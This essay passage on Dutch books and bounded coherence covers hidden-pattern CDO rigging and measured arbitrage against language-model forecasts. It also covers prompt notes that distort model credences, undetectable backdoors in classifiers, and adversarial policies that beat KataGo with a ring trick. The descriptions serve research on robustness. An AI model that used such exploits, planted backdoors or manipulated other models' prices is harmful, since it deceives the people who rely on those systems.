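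In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo explained the difference with a story about a schoolteacher who wants to embarrass the young Carl Friedrich Gauss in front of the class. If typical problems are hard but one-way functions don't exist, the teacher can set a problem that Gauss can't solve, but can't show the class the answer. If one-way functions exist, the teacher can set such a problem and also show the answer. Their existence would imply that P and NP differ, but nobody knows whether the reverse is true. Factoring is probably not NP-hard.

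When neither side has a secret, a hard problem favours whoever has more computing power. Braverman and Pasricha give an example in *The computational hardness of pricing compound options*, which concerns options to buy or sell other options. With three or four levels of options, pricing to an accuracy of 0.001 can take around 10^18 or 10^24 queries, so a superintelligence may have a real advantage over people because it would have the better computers.

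A one-way function may still reveal parts of its input. For example, the product of two large primes reveals the last binary digit of each, which must be 1. In 1989 Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin found a general way around this. The bookmaker picks a random set of the secret's binary digits and sells a bet on whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even. An agent that could predict the answer noticeably better than a coin toss could also recover the secret.

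A large enough quantum computer would defeat the version with primes, because Peter Shor showed in 1994 that it could factor numbers in polynomial time. The bookmaker could then switch to another candidate, since cryptographers have proposed several for which nobody knows a fast quantum algorithm. But a superintelligence might discover fast methods that people don't know, and the bookmaker couldn't rule this out in advance.

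### Dutch book or better information

Hacking pointed out that a bookmaker who knows more than the bettor can produce a trivial kind of Dutch book. In his example, as Lingamneni retells it, someone pays 0.50 for a bet that a quarter will land tails, unaware that the bookmaker has supplied a coin with two heads. The bettor loses in every outcome that can actually happen. Lingamneni thinks this is outside the spirit of the definition, because in a Dutch book the bettor must lose in every outcome they regard as logically possible, and tails is one of them.

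By that test, the secret primes also seem to be a case of better information. The agent can't rule out either value of any digit, and its credences match a coherent probability distribution in which all 1,400 digits are independent coin tosses.

However, no amount of thinking would reveal the second head to the bettor with the quarter, who would have to look at the coin. The agent already has all the information it needs, because the published product determines every digit. A logically omniscient agent would therefore be safe from the bookmaker with the primes but not from the one with the coin. The agent can also check by a single division whether any particular number is the secret prime, but it can't do this for 2^1400 candidates. Lingamneni's own example of a large set of possibilities differs because all of them really are possible. He could eat falafel or not on each of the 31 days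 of January, which gives 2,147,483,648 combinations of lunches.

The agent loses 700 either way, but whether this is a Dutch book depends on which standard of coherence we apply. Ideal coherence considers only the logically possible worlds, and by that standard the agent is about as incoherent as it could be on these bets. Under a standard of approximable coherence that counts every world the agent can't efficiently exclude, it made no mistake and lost to someone who knows more.

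The example also shows a limit to Arbital's argument that a superintelligence will be efficient relative to people because it could use any reasoning that would let them predict its errors. Here the reasoning starts from a prime that the machine doesn't have. A person with the prime and a laptop can tell which digits are 0, where the machine's credence is too high, and which are 1, where it is too low. Efficiency therefore has to be relative to what the observer knows as well as to how well the observer thinks. Yudkowsky's third premise, that people can predict a costly incoherence only if finding it would take the machine little computation, is false for problems that people have constructed themselves.

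His conclusion may still describe the machine's behavior, because even a machine that can't predict the digits can easily infer that the person who made up the number knows them.

### Bad loans in a hidden pattern

A financial contract can contain the same trap. Arora and colleagues imagine one that includes a 1,000-digit number and pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of that number's factors. A seller who knows the factors can price the contract about as well as anyone can predict unemployment, but even Goldman Sachs would not know what to pay. A set of slides by Arora, Barak and colleagues, *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*, gives a similar example using the Dow Jones index and the first five digits of a factor.

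Nobody trades contracts like these, but the paper's main result is that sellers could do something similar with collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which were central to the 2008 financial crisis. A simple CDO pools 100 mortgages that each pay 1 million dollars unless the borrower defaults. The bank sells a claim to the first 80 million dollars and keeps the rest. If each borrower has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting and the defaults are independent, the buyer has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing anything.

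Buyers have reason to worry that the bank knows which loans are bad (the "lemons"). The economist Peter DeMarzo showed in 2005 that a single CDO greatly reduces this problem, because the value of the claim the bank sells depends very little on what the bank knows. Arora and colleagues ask what happens when a bank sells many CDOs and can choose which loans go into each.

In their model, loans come in classes, such as mortgages from one region to borrowers with similar credit scores. Every loan in a lemon class defaults, and every other loan has a 50% chance of defaulting. The bank knows which classes are lemons, while buyers know only how many there might be. Everyone can see which classes each CDO draws on.

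Princeton CITP's *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a plain account of the paper, uses an example with 1,000 products and 1,000 asset classes. To illustrate the trick, suppose each product contains 100 loans from different classes and pays a fixed sum unless more than 65 of them default. If 50 of the classes are lemons and the bank spreads them at random, each product has about five bad loans, and about five products fail. If the bank instead puts 40 bad loans into each of 125 products and none into the rest, about 110 fail.

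A buyer could catch a trick this crude by counting the products each pair of classes shares. Two lemon classes would share about 80, compared with about 10 for two ordinary classes. To escape detection, the bank has to rig the products more lightly, so that chance overlaps in the otherwise random arrangement hide the pattern.

If we connect each product to the classes it draws on, the rigged products and the lemon classes form a patch with unusually many connections, called a dense subgraph. Arora and colleagues assume that, for suitable sizes, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish a random network from one in which someone planted such a patch. This assumption is more specialised than P ≠ NP because it concerns typical networks. Cryptographers have proposed a code based on a similar assumption. The 2011 magazine version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial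 Products* adds that quantum computers don't seem to affect the assumption about planted patches. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible patch and would know that one this dense almost never arises by chance.

The paper measures the harm by how much less the products pay when lemons are present. Let n be the expected number of lemon classes. If there are four asset classes for every product and 400 loans in each product, its formulas give roughly the following losses, leaving out constant factors:

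| What the bank sells | Lemons spread at random | Lemons in a hidden pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, without any CDO | n | n |
| CDOs that pay all or nothing | 0.2n | 2n |
| CDOs where the buyer's loss grows with the defaults | 0.01n | 0.1n |

An all-or-nothing CDO therefore protects buyers who can detect the pattern but makes matters worse for those who can't. A CDO built from other all-or-nothing CDOs is more extreme, because its buyers lose almost nothing if the arrangement is random and almost everything if the bank has rigged it.

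These results describe very large markets in a simplified model, and they aren't evidence that any bank has done this. In some versions of the model, buyers can't prove that the bank rigged the products even after losing their money, which would make the theory hard to test against historical records. In the best-known allegation from the period, the American financial regulator alleged that Goldman Sachs had let an investor who was betting against a product called Abacus help choose the loans in it. The buyers lost almost 1 billion dollars. The alleged scheme needed no computational trick, because the buyers didn't know how Goldman had selected the loans.

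### Contracts that leave no room for a pattern

The trick works because the number of defaults in a pool of D loans usually varies by only about the square root of D, so a similar number of extra lemons is enough to change the outcome. Arora and colleagues suggest contracts that pay according to some other function of the defaults. For example, if a contract paid out only when the number of defaults was odd, 99 lemons in a pool of 100 would make no difference, because the one good loan would still keep the odds even. But few investors want a contract that can pay more when another borrower defaults. Another contract could put the loans into groups of three, take the majority result in each group, then group those results in threes and repeat until one is left. With 729 loans, a seller would need at least 64 lemons to be sure of a bad result, while the square root of 729 is only 27.

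In *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, Zuckerman (2010) keeps the contracts unchanged but restricts how the seller can assign loans to them. The seller must use a published network that spreads any small set of loans widely, and can choose only which loan goes in which position. Checking whether an arbitrary network has this property seems to be hard, but mathematicians can construct particular networks and prove that they have it. The buyer then only has to confirm that the seller used the published network.

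Suppose each loan appears in 20 products, and any 50 loans together appear in at least 950 different products out of a possible 1,000. Wherever the seller puts 50 lemons, at most 50 of their 1,000 appearances are repeats, so at least 900 products contain exactly one lemon. Zuckerman proves that the seller's choice of positions then changes the total value by at most a tenth of a simple upper limit on the damage. The buyer still bears the ordinary cost of the lemons, and the guarantee doesn't apply if each loan appears in too many products. He notes that a seller might adopt such a network to attract buyers, or a regulator might require it. Shuffling the loans with a code based on the current time would be less safe, because the seller could try different times until one gave a profitable arrangement.

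An agent could apply the same idea to the primes by betting only on numbers that it had helped to choose.

### Reading the offer

The simplest defence is to treat the offer of a bet as evidence. *Update, Probability, and Belief*, a set of lecture slides, describes two people who are unsure which of three situations they are in. One learns something about their situation that the other doesn't. The slides conclude that the less informed person would be unwise to bet on her beliefs, and that she can infer something about the situation from the bets the other is willing to make.

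In the primes example, suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the person selling a bet knows the digit. The bet is worthless if the seller knows and worth 0.50 otherwise, so on average it is worth 0.495, which is less than the price, and the agent should refuse. If the chance is 90 per cent, the bet is worth only 0.05. When valuing the bet, the agent needs to use its credence in the digit given that somebody has chosen to make the offer. The credence it had before hearing the offer doesn't need to change.

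The full set of offers would reveal the secret. If the bookmaker sells only losing bets, each offer shows the agent a digit, and the agent can write down the last 1,401 digits of the prime. A method based on one that Don Coppersmith published in 1996 will then quickly find the other 99. To avoid this, the bookmaker could bet on one digit each of 1,400 different products, or persuade the agent to commit to its prices before seeing which side the bookmaker will take.

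In 1982 Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general result about such situations, the no-trade theorem. Suppose traders begin with the same prior probabilities and have already made every trade that benefits them all. Some then receive private information. If everyone's willingness to make a further trade is common knowledge (everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on), then nobody expects to gain from that trade. A bet only moves money from one side to the other, so each side has good reason to refuse a bet that the other has good reason to want.

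The theorem assumes that traders draw every conclusion their information supports, which would include factoring the product. So it doesn't strictly apply to an agent with limited computing power. But the agent only needs to conclude that a puzzle's author probably knows its answer, which is much easier than factoring.

The theorem doesn't rule out ordinary trade, because people have other reasons to trade. A farmer who sells wheat in advance at a fixed price wants protection from falling prices and may know no more about future prices than the buyer does. An agent that refuses to trade with anyone who might know more than it does will also refuse the farmer.

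### Margins and limits

Walley's separate buying and selling prices can protect an agent from better-informed customers as well as from its own inconsistencies. The agent can widen the gap between the two prices when more of its customers are likely to know the answer. Suppose one customer in ten knows the digit, and the other nine buy or sell at random. If the agent buys at 0.45 and sells at 0.55, it loses 0.45 to the informed customer and gains 0.05 on average from each of the others, so it breaks even. If every customer knows the digit, the agent has to buy at 0 and sell at 1, which amounts to refusing to bet.

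This protection leaves honest customers worse off, and the agent misses some good deals. Each of Elga's two bets costs 10 dollars and pays 25, one if X is true and the other if X is false. An agent with a single credence always buys at least one, because it buys the first if its credence in X is at least 0.4 and the second if its credence is at most 0.6. An agent whose credence ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, and which judges each bet by the least favourable credence in that range, values each at 7.50 dollars. It therefore refuses both and gives up the certain profit of 5 dollars from buying the pair. It could avoid this by considering the bets together, which is easy with only two.

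A limit on stakes is cruder and doesn't require estimating what each customer knows. If the agent never stakes more than 10 with any customer, the bookmaker with the primes wins at most 10 instead of 700. The limit deters a bookmaker who needs a lot of computing power to find an inconsistency, but this one needs very little to generate a new pair of primes. The bookmaker can return under a thousand names and win 10 each time, unless the agent also limits its total stake on bets of this type.

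### When refusing is costly

A superintelligence that doesn't need the bets loses very little by refusing every strange offer. In the CDO market, however, both sides need the trade. Arora and colleagues consider a bank that values a loan at 90 per cent of what it is worth to buyers, because it would rather have cash. In their example, a bank with an average number of lemons that sells nothing loses 9 per cent of what its assets would be worth without lemons. If buyers have unlimited computing power and can verify that the bank hasn't rigged its CDOs, the loss is about 2.34 per cent. If buyers can't verify this and always assume the worst, the loss is about 8.54 per cent, only slightly better than selling nothing. The bank would do better to sell the loans without any CDO, at a loss of about 6.23 per cent. The exact figures depend on assumptions about how much the CDOs might pay, but suspicion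 can destroy most of the benefit of trade even when nobody cheats.

Some agents have a duty to trade. A firm that has promised to quote prices all day can widen its margins, but it breaks its contract if it stops quoting. Others already own assets they can't evaluate. A fund that discovers it might hold rigged CDOs must either sell them at a low price or keep them.

If the agent has to bet but can choose its side, it can toss a coin. In the example with the primes, the bookmaker is certain to win only because it picks its side after seeing the agent's price. If the agent picks at random instead, it wins half the bets on average, whatever the bookmaker knows. A bookmaker that can choose its customers would never agree to this, but the method is useful when an agent must choose between two options that someone else designed.

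Tossing a coin helps less when the agent needs what the other party is selling. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a company that trains a classifier for a client can hide a backdoor in it. Anyone with the secret key can then change the classifier's answer by slightly altering the input, but no efficient test of the classifier's answers will reveal the backdoor. A bank that wants a classifier to approve loans could refuse to buy one, but it would then have to train its own.

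## Dutch books measured against language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will give a probability for almost any claim. A researcher can treat those probabilities as prices and calculate what a bookmaker could have earned from them. None of the models tested so far is a superintelligence. In the experiments below, the profits are hypothetical, because no model placed a bet or had a chance to refuse one. The results are therefore evidence about whether inconsistencies exist and how large they are, but not about whether a model would accept the trades.

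### Fourteen questions about a share

Andrews and Sarkar asked fifteen models to forecast share returns. They drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two shares for each date, for 100 cases. For each case, they gave the model the share's previous 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and asked for probabilities for the 14 claims described earlier about which of four ranges the next day's return would fall in. They presented each claim in a separate session, so the model had no access to its other answers. With all the variations, they collected 365,100 answers.

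For each set of answers, a linear program found the bookmaker's best bets and the arbitrage profit. The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. The average arbitrage profit against it was 0.002067, so a bookmaker with a total stake of 1,000 could be sure of winning about 2 on average. The profit was at least 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases and at least 0.01 in six. Rounding the answers to four decimal places could produce a profit of at most 0.00005, so it can't explain these results.

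The earlier example from this study was unusually bad. Its profit of 0.01113 per unit staked was more than five times GPT-OSS-120B's average.

At the other end, Mistral Small 3.2 had an average arbitrage profit of 0.1994, about a hundred times as high. The arbitrage profit equals the largest correction the credences need, so making this model coherent would mean changing at least one of its 14 answers by about 0.2 on average. A margin of 0.01 on each bet would have covered GPT-OSS-120B's losses in 94 of the 100 cases, but it would have barely reduced Mistral Small's.

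Questions that linked two shares made the models' answers less coherent. If a bookmaker can bet only on each share separately, the arbitrage profit for both together is the larger of the two separate profits. Andrews and Sarkar added 16 questions about combinations, such as whether share A would fall in its lowest range and share B in its highest. This raised the average profit by 0.00244, which is more than GPT-OSS-120B's average profit in the basic test.

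A longer list gives the bookmaker more to choose from, so another comparison used lists of equal length. Some lists contained a complete breakdown of one claim. For example, if share A is in its lowest range, share B must be in one of its own four ranges, so the probabilities of those four combinations should add up to the probability that share A is in its lowest range. Other lists had as many combinations but no complete breakdown. The lists with a breakdown were more profitable, by 0.00097 for two shares and by 0.0021 for one share on two days.

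These inconsistencies are easy to find, unlike long or hidden schemes. The basic test has four worlds, and the largest version, which covers four days, has 256. A model with access to ordinary software could have run the same linear program and corrected its own prices.

### How the wording changes the price

The remaining experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B. In one, Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, saying for instance that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70 per cent. Most of the seven notes raised the arbitrage profit, in the worst cases about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note saying that the person felt optimistic about the share and from one saying that they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent.

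A bookmaker could use such a note to create an inconsistency instead of searching for one. Suppose a model would normally give 0.30 to a claim and 0.70 to its negation, and the gut feeling in the note moves each answer a quarter of the way towards 0.70. The model then gives 0.40 to the claim and 0.70 to its negation, so the bookmaker can sell it both bets for 1.10 and pay out 1 whether or not the claim is true.

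Relevant information didn't always help either. Naming the company raised the profit, and adding a recent headline about the company raised it further. Listing how often the past 60 returns had fallen in each range lowered it. But when the researchers told the model to work out those frequencies itself, use them as starting estimates and then apply its judgement, the profit rose sharply. Like the credences of the machine that stores a sample of worlds, the frequencies are coherent by construction, so the inconsistency must have come from the model's arithmetic or from its judgement, which it applied separately to each question.

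Grouping the questions helped most. Asking about a claim and its negation together lowered the profit, though asking about two loosely related claims together raised it. When all 14 questions came in one request, the profit almost vanished, and the remainder was about the size that rounding would produce. So this model can give coherent answers when given all the questions at once. A bookmaker would therefore do better to collect prices in separate sessions, just as it would do better to trade with copies of a machine that don't share their records.

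Averaging up to five answers to each question reduced the inconsistency only a little, because 95 per cent of the answers were identical in all five runs. Most of the inconsistency was therefore stable, so a bookmaker who found a profitable set of bets could probably come back later and find the same prices.

### Incoherence as variation between runs

Some researchers use "incoherence" to mean a different fault, the tendency to answer the same question differently each time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's error into two parts, usually after asking each question at least 30 times. Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the error caused by scatter around that average. The paper defines error-incoherence as variance's share of the total error, which ranges from 0 for a model that always picks the same wrong answer to 1 for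 a model whose errors are all scatter.

Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions in tests of scientific knowledge, programming and safety. The effect of model size was mixed. Larger models in the Qwen3 family had lower error-incoherence on easy questions but higher on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. For example, a small model might have a total error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a larger one a total error of 0.10, of which 0.05 is variance. The larger model has half the variance, but its error-incoherence is 50 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the small model.

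The measure also doesn't capture the kind of inconsistency de Finetti's theorem is about. If an agent gives 0.6 to heads and 0.7 to tails every time it is asked, its answers have no variance, but it loses 0.30 every time. Variation can still cost an agent money if a bookmaker can ask for prices repeatedly, as with the machine that drew new worlds for every question. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers. They doubt that this is practical for actions that can't be undone, but an agent can average its estimates before it posts a price.

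They also report a 2023 survey by their co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. One group ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent an entity seemed to the first group, the less coherent it tended to seem to the second. This is weak evidence about Dutch books, since a company with dozens of unrelated projects may seem incoherent and still quote consistent prices.

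### Whether stronger models are more coherent

Better forecasters tend to be more coherent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ten kinds of check. In one, the model gives the probability of a claim, the probability of a second claim if the first is true, and the probability of both. The product of the first two should equal the third. Models with smaller violations, averaged over all the checks, also predicted real events more accurately. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9 for some checks, including those on conditional probabilities, but other checks were almost uninformative.

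Paleka and colleagues mainly measure the profit a bookmaker can guarantee against a dealer who moves the price as the bookmaker trades. This measure penalizes mistakes near 0 and 1 more heavily than the arbitrage profit does. For example, credences of 0.50 and 0.60 in a claim and its negation add up to 1.10, and credences of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.90. Both totals are off by 0.10 and the arbitrage profit is 0.05 in both cases, but the first pair scores about 0.010 on their measure and the second about 0.057. This fits the intuition that it is worse to price an event at 0.01 instead of 0.11 than at 0.50 instead of 0.40.

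Andrews and Sarkar found a similar relationship. When they ranked their fifteen models by coherence and by forecasting error, the rank correlation was 0.9143, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average Brier scores between 0.1966 and 0.2157. Some of the models were trained on data from after the dates they were forecasting. A model that had memorized the outcomes would be both accurate and coherent, which could account for part of the correlation. But no model can have memorized many of the outcomes, or its Brier score would have been much closer to 0.

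General ability seems to matter less. GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are newer and much stronger at most tasks. Andrews and Sarkar chose it as their main model because it had looked unusually coherent in earlier trials on other data. They haven't tested whether the ranking holds for other questions or other ways of asking.

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and co-authors, reached a more favourable conclusion about preferences. The researchers asked models to choose between outcomes, fitted utilities to the choices, and concluded that language models have coherent value systems that become more coherent as models grow. However, utilities can fit almost all of a model's choices even when some of those choices form cycles, and a bookmaker needs only one cycle. A hundred outcomes contain 161,700 groups of three. If one group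 in a thousand formed a cycle, the bookmaker would have about 160 to choose from.

### The same claim in two languages

Dragonevskiy looked for Dutch books against four much smaller models, with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The claims were about such things as capital cities, mountain heights and a set of fictional objects. He asked about them in Russian, with "yes" or "no" as the answer, and in English, with "true" or "false". He also tried a numbered choice in Russian, but the answers were so erratic that he left that format out of the later analysis.

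Before starting, he had decided to abandon the project if the median arbitrage profit was below 0.05 for every model. This was the case, with medians between 0 and 0.024. He accepted that result for bets within a single format, then examined the data in other ways. The most striking profits came from buying a bet in one format and selling the same bet in the other:

| Model | Average profit per unit staked | Claims with a profit above 0.25 |
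|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.070 | 7.5% |

A profit above 0.25 means that the model's credence in a claim differed by more than 0.5 between the two formats. The largest Qwen model was almost perfectly coherent about capitals and people's ages, but for mountain heights and river lengths the median profit from negations and rewordings was 0.43 and 0.48. The maximum profit is 0.5, which a bookmaker earns when the model is certain of both a claim and its negation, or certain of a claim in one language and certain that it is false in the other.

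Measurement errors can make a model look incoherent. Dragonevskiy took each credence from the probabilities the model gave to the first token of its answer. He discarded his first run after finding that a Cyrillic letter he had used as an option label was also the first token of the Russian word for "true". This overlap had reversed some of the answers.

Low profits can mislead too. Dragonevskiy later found that the largest Qwen model gave credences close to 0 or 1 to nearly everything, including claims about fictional objects, about which it had no evidence. Such answers are often coherent even when they are wrong, for the same reason as those of the machine with one stored world. So part of the apparent improvement with size in the Qwen family was only increased confidence. SmolLM3 didn't have this problem, because it was much more confident about real things than fictional ones.

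### Does predicting text create inconsistency?

Dragonevskiy has a theoretical explanation for the gap between formats. Language models first learn to predict the next word in a large collection of text, and he argues that even a perfect predictor would be inconsistent.

Suppose half the text about a certain painting comes from a critic who says it is genuine, and half from a critic who says it is a fake. The first critic writes formally 80 per cent of the time and the second only 20 per cent. A perfect predictor of this text treats style as evidence about who is writing, so it gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 when asked formally whether the painting is genuine, and 0.20 when asked informally. A bookmaker can sell it a bet on the painting for 0.80 in a formal session and buy the same bet for 0.20 in an informal one. The payouts cancel, and the bookmaker keeps 0.60, or 0.30 per unit of total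 stake. More text or a larger model wouldn't help, because the predictor is already perfect.

Dragonevskiy agrees that the predictor has made no mistake, since the style is evidence about the critic. But whoever asks the question can choose the style, Dragonevskiy points out, and their choice has nothing to do with the painting. The loss comes from using a prediction of what a critic would write as the price of a bet on the painting.

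The argument is valid for a machine that only predicts text, but developers usually train their models further, to answer as one consistent assistant. If this training succeeded completely, the style of a question would no longer affect the answer and the gap would close. The theorem doesn't establish how close real training comes to this. The theorem also explains the measurements only loosely. It predicts inconsistency where writers disagree, but the largest Qwen model was least consistent about mountains and rivers, where gaps in its factual knowledge are the likelier cause. Dragonevskiy acknowledges that finding a pattern that matches a theorem after the fact doesn't test the theorem.

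### Training against a bookmaker

His other four experiments tried to remove the inconsistency. He trained the smallest Qwen model to answer factual questions, with a penalty equal to the largest profit a bookmaker could make by betting only on a claim and its negation, or on one claim in two formats. In the first four runs, the median profit from negations fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for models trained on the facts alone. But two of the four models became coherent by giving credences that no longer tracked which claims were true. This kind of training can fail by pushing every credence to about 0.5, or by producing extreme credences that are consistent with one another but not with the facts.

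The next experiment added a penalty for inaccurate credences in claims whose truth was known, and eight of ten runs then avoided this failure. A later one separated the effects of the two penalties:

| Training | Profit from negations (median) | Profit from rewordings (average) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and accuracy penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, accuracy penalty and bookmaker | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

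The accuracy penalty accounts for some of the improvement on negations, but only the bookmaker reduced the profit from rewordings. The models with both penalties answered 84.8 per cent of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2 per cent for those trained on facts alone, so training for coherence didn't make them less accurate.

The results only partly support Dragonevskiy's prediction that training against bookmakers at one level won't make a model coherent at the next. He trained on pairs of claims and tested on groups of three. In the first experiment, coherence about conjunctions didn't clearly change, as he predicted. But in the second, coherence about chains of comparisons ("A is higher than B, B is higher than C, so A is higher than C") improved in all ten runs.

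In another experiment, the bookmaker was a small program that had to learn which packages of bets to buy. It chose from eight at a time, of which four were genuine and four relied on a false logical connection, and it had no labels showing which were which. Using only the prices and superficial features of the wording, it learned to put 75 per cent of its money on the genuine ones. This suggests that a bookmaker may be able to find inconsistent prices without understanding why they are inconsistent.

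The method also worked on a model from another family, Phi-3.5, where the profit from rewordings fell from 0.125 to 0.061. With the largest Qwen model, one of four runs failed badly, although different settings worked in a few later trials. These results come from a single author whose work has had no outside peer review. He recorded his predictions in his own dated files rather than in a public registry.

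Correcting a model's answers without retraining it has been less successful. Paleka and colleagues wrote a program that asks a model several related questions and adjusts its answers to remove the arbitrage between them. The adjusted answers did better on the checks the program used but not on others, and the forecasts became no more accurate. When Dragonevskiy replaced his untrained model's credences with the nearest coherent ones, the share of correct answers rose from 52.7 to 61.2 per cent for pairs of negations but fell from 50.0 to 46.8 per cent for rewordings.

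That fall is compatible with the theorem that moving to the nearest coherent credences improves the Brier score in every world. Suppose a model gives a true claim 0.6 in one wording and 0.2 in another. Replacing both with 0.4 improves the total Brier score from 0.80 to 0.72, but the model now gives the claim less than 0.5 in both wordings instead of one.

### Can a language model ever be coherent?

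The philosopher Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that no amount of scaling will make language models coherent. In his main example, A and B can't both be true, and a model is undecided between three views of how likely they are. Each view is coherent. When someone asks for a probability, the model gives the answer with the most weight behind it:

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
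|---|---|---|---|---|
| First view | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second view | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third view | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Model's answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

The second and third views disagree about A and about B, so the first view's answer has the most weight on both questions. But they agree about "A or B", and together they outweigh the first view. If each bet pays 100 dollars, the model will buy a bet on A for 30 dollars and a bet on B for 40, and sell a bet on "A or B" for 30. The payouts cancel, and it loses 40 dollars. A person who was unsure between the three views would use the weighted averages, which are coherent. If the model picks its answers at random in proportion to their weights, as chatbots often do, the answers will contradict each other even more.

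Preferences can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the model gives a weight of 0.4 to the ranking ABC (A best, C worst) and 0.2 each to BCA, CAB and CBA. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a total weight of 0.6. The company board voted in a circle for the same reason, with the directors' rankings in place of the model's.

Goldstein assumes that the weights behind a model's answers to different questions fit together logically, and that the model stays uncertain about which number or choice to give. The second assumption is more doubtful, because a model could work out the weighted average first and then be nearly certain that it should write "21%". Goldstein replies that training discourages such certainty because the training text contains many different answers. Yet GPT-OSS-120B gave the same probability, to four decimal places, in all five runs for 95 per cent of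 the questions about shares, which suggests that a model can be close to certain of its answer. Its prices were still inconsistent, but apparently for some other reason. Goldstein's argument therefore identifies one way a language model can be incoherent, but does not prove that every language model must be.

He also accepts that a model may avoid being Dutch-booked if all the questions come in one conversation, since it can then make each answer fit the earlier ones. Arbitrage profit nearly disappeared when GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 questions together, which supports this.

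Goldstein suggests that if language models ever turned against people, people could use money pumps to take the models' resources, and that this might work even if the models knew about the weakness. The plan would work only if a model decided on each trade in a fresh conversation, with no record of the others. A machine that managed real money would probably record its trades, and it could use ordinary software to check its prices before quoting them.

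## Superhuman Go programs and prediction markets that were exploited

Nobody lost money in the experiments on language models. But people have repeatedly beaten a Go program that is normally far stronger than any human, using a trick it fails to recognise. Traders have also made money from contradictory prices on prediction markets.

### The ring trick

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. From a position, its neural network suggests likely next moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo searches through possible continuations and applies the network to the resulting positions. Each step of this search is called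 a visit, and 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but didn't use its weights. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

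The first adversary took only 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, by tricking it into passing too early and ending the game while behind on points. The researchers added a rule to stop KataGo passing early, and this adversary then lost all 1,000 games. When they repeated the training, they got a different attack. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Training it took about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute. Its results against KataGo without the passing rule were:

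| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

Amateurs can beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that it beats KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness rather than by playing better Go.

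A person can use the trick without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. For comparison, Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a match that Shin, the world's strongest professional, won 2–1 after receiving two extra stones and more time. The organisers had hoped this handicap would make the chances roughly equal.

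### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after more training against the improved networks, the adversary used a slightly different version of the attack to win 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

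Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two others. In the first, they spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. A convolutional network analyses the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches, while a transformer can relate distant points directly. If KataGo failed to recognise rings because of its convolutional design, the transformer should have been safe.

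New ring attacks worked against all three, even when the defended program used 65,536 visits per move:

| Defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 42% |
| Transformer | 78% |

The first figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI. The two networks faced different adversaries, so the figure doesn't imply that KataGo's defences got worse between December and May.

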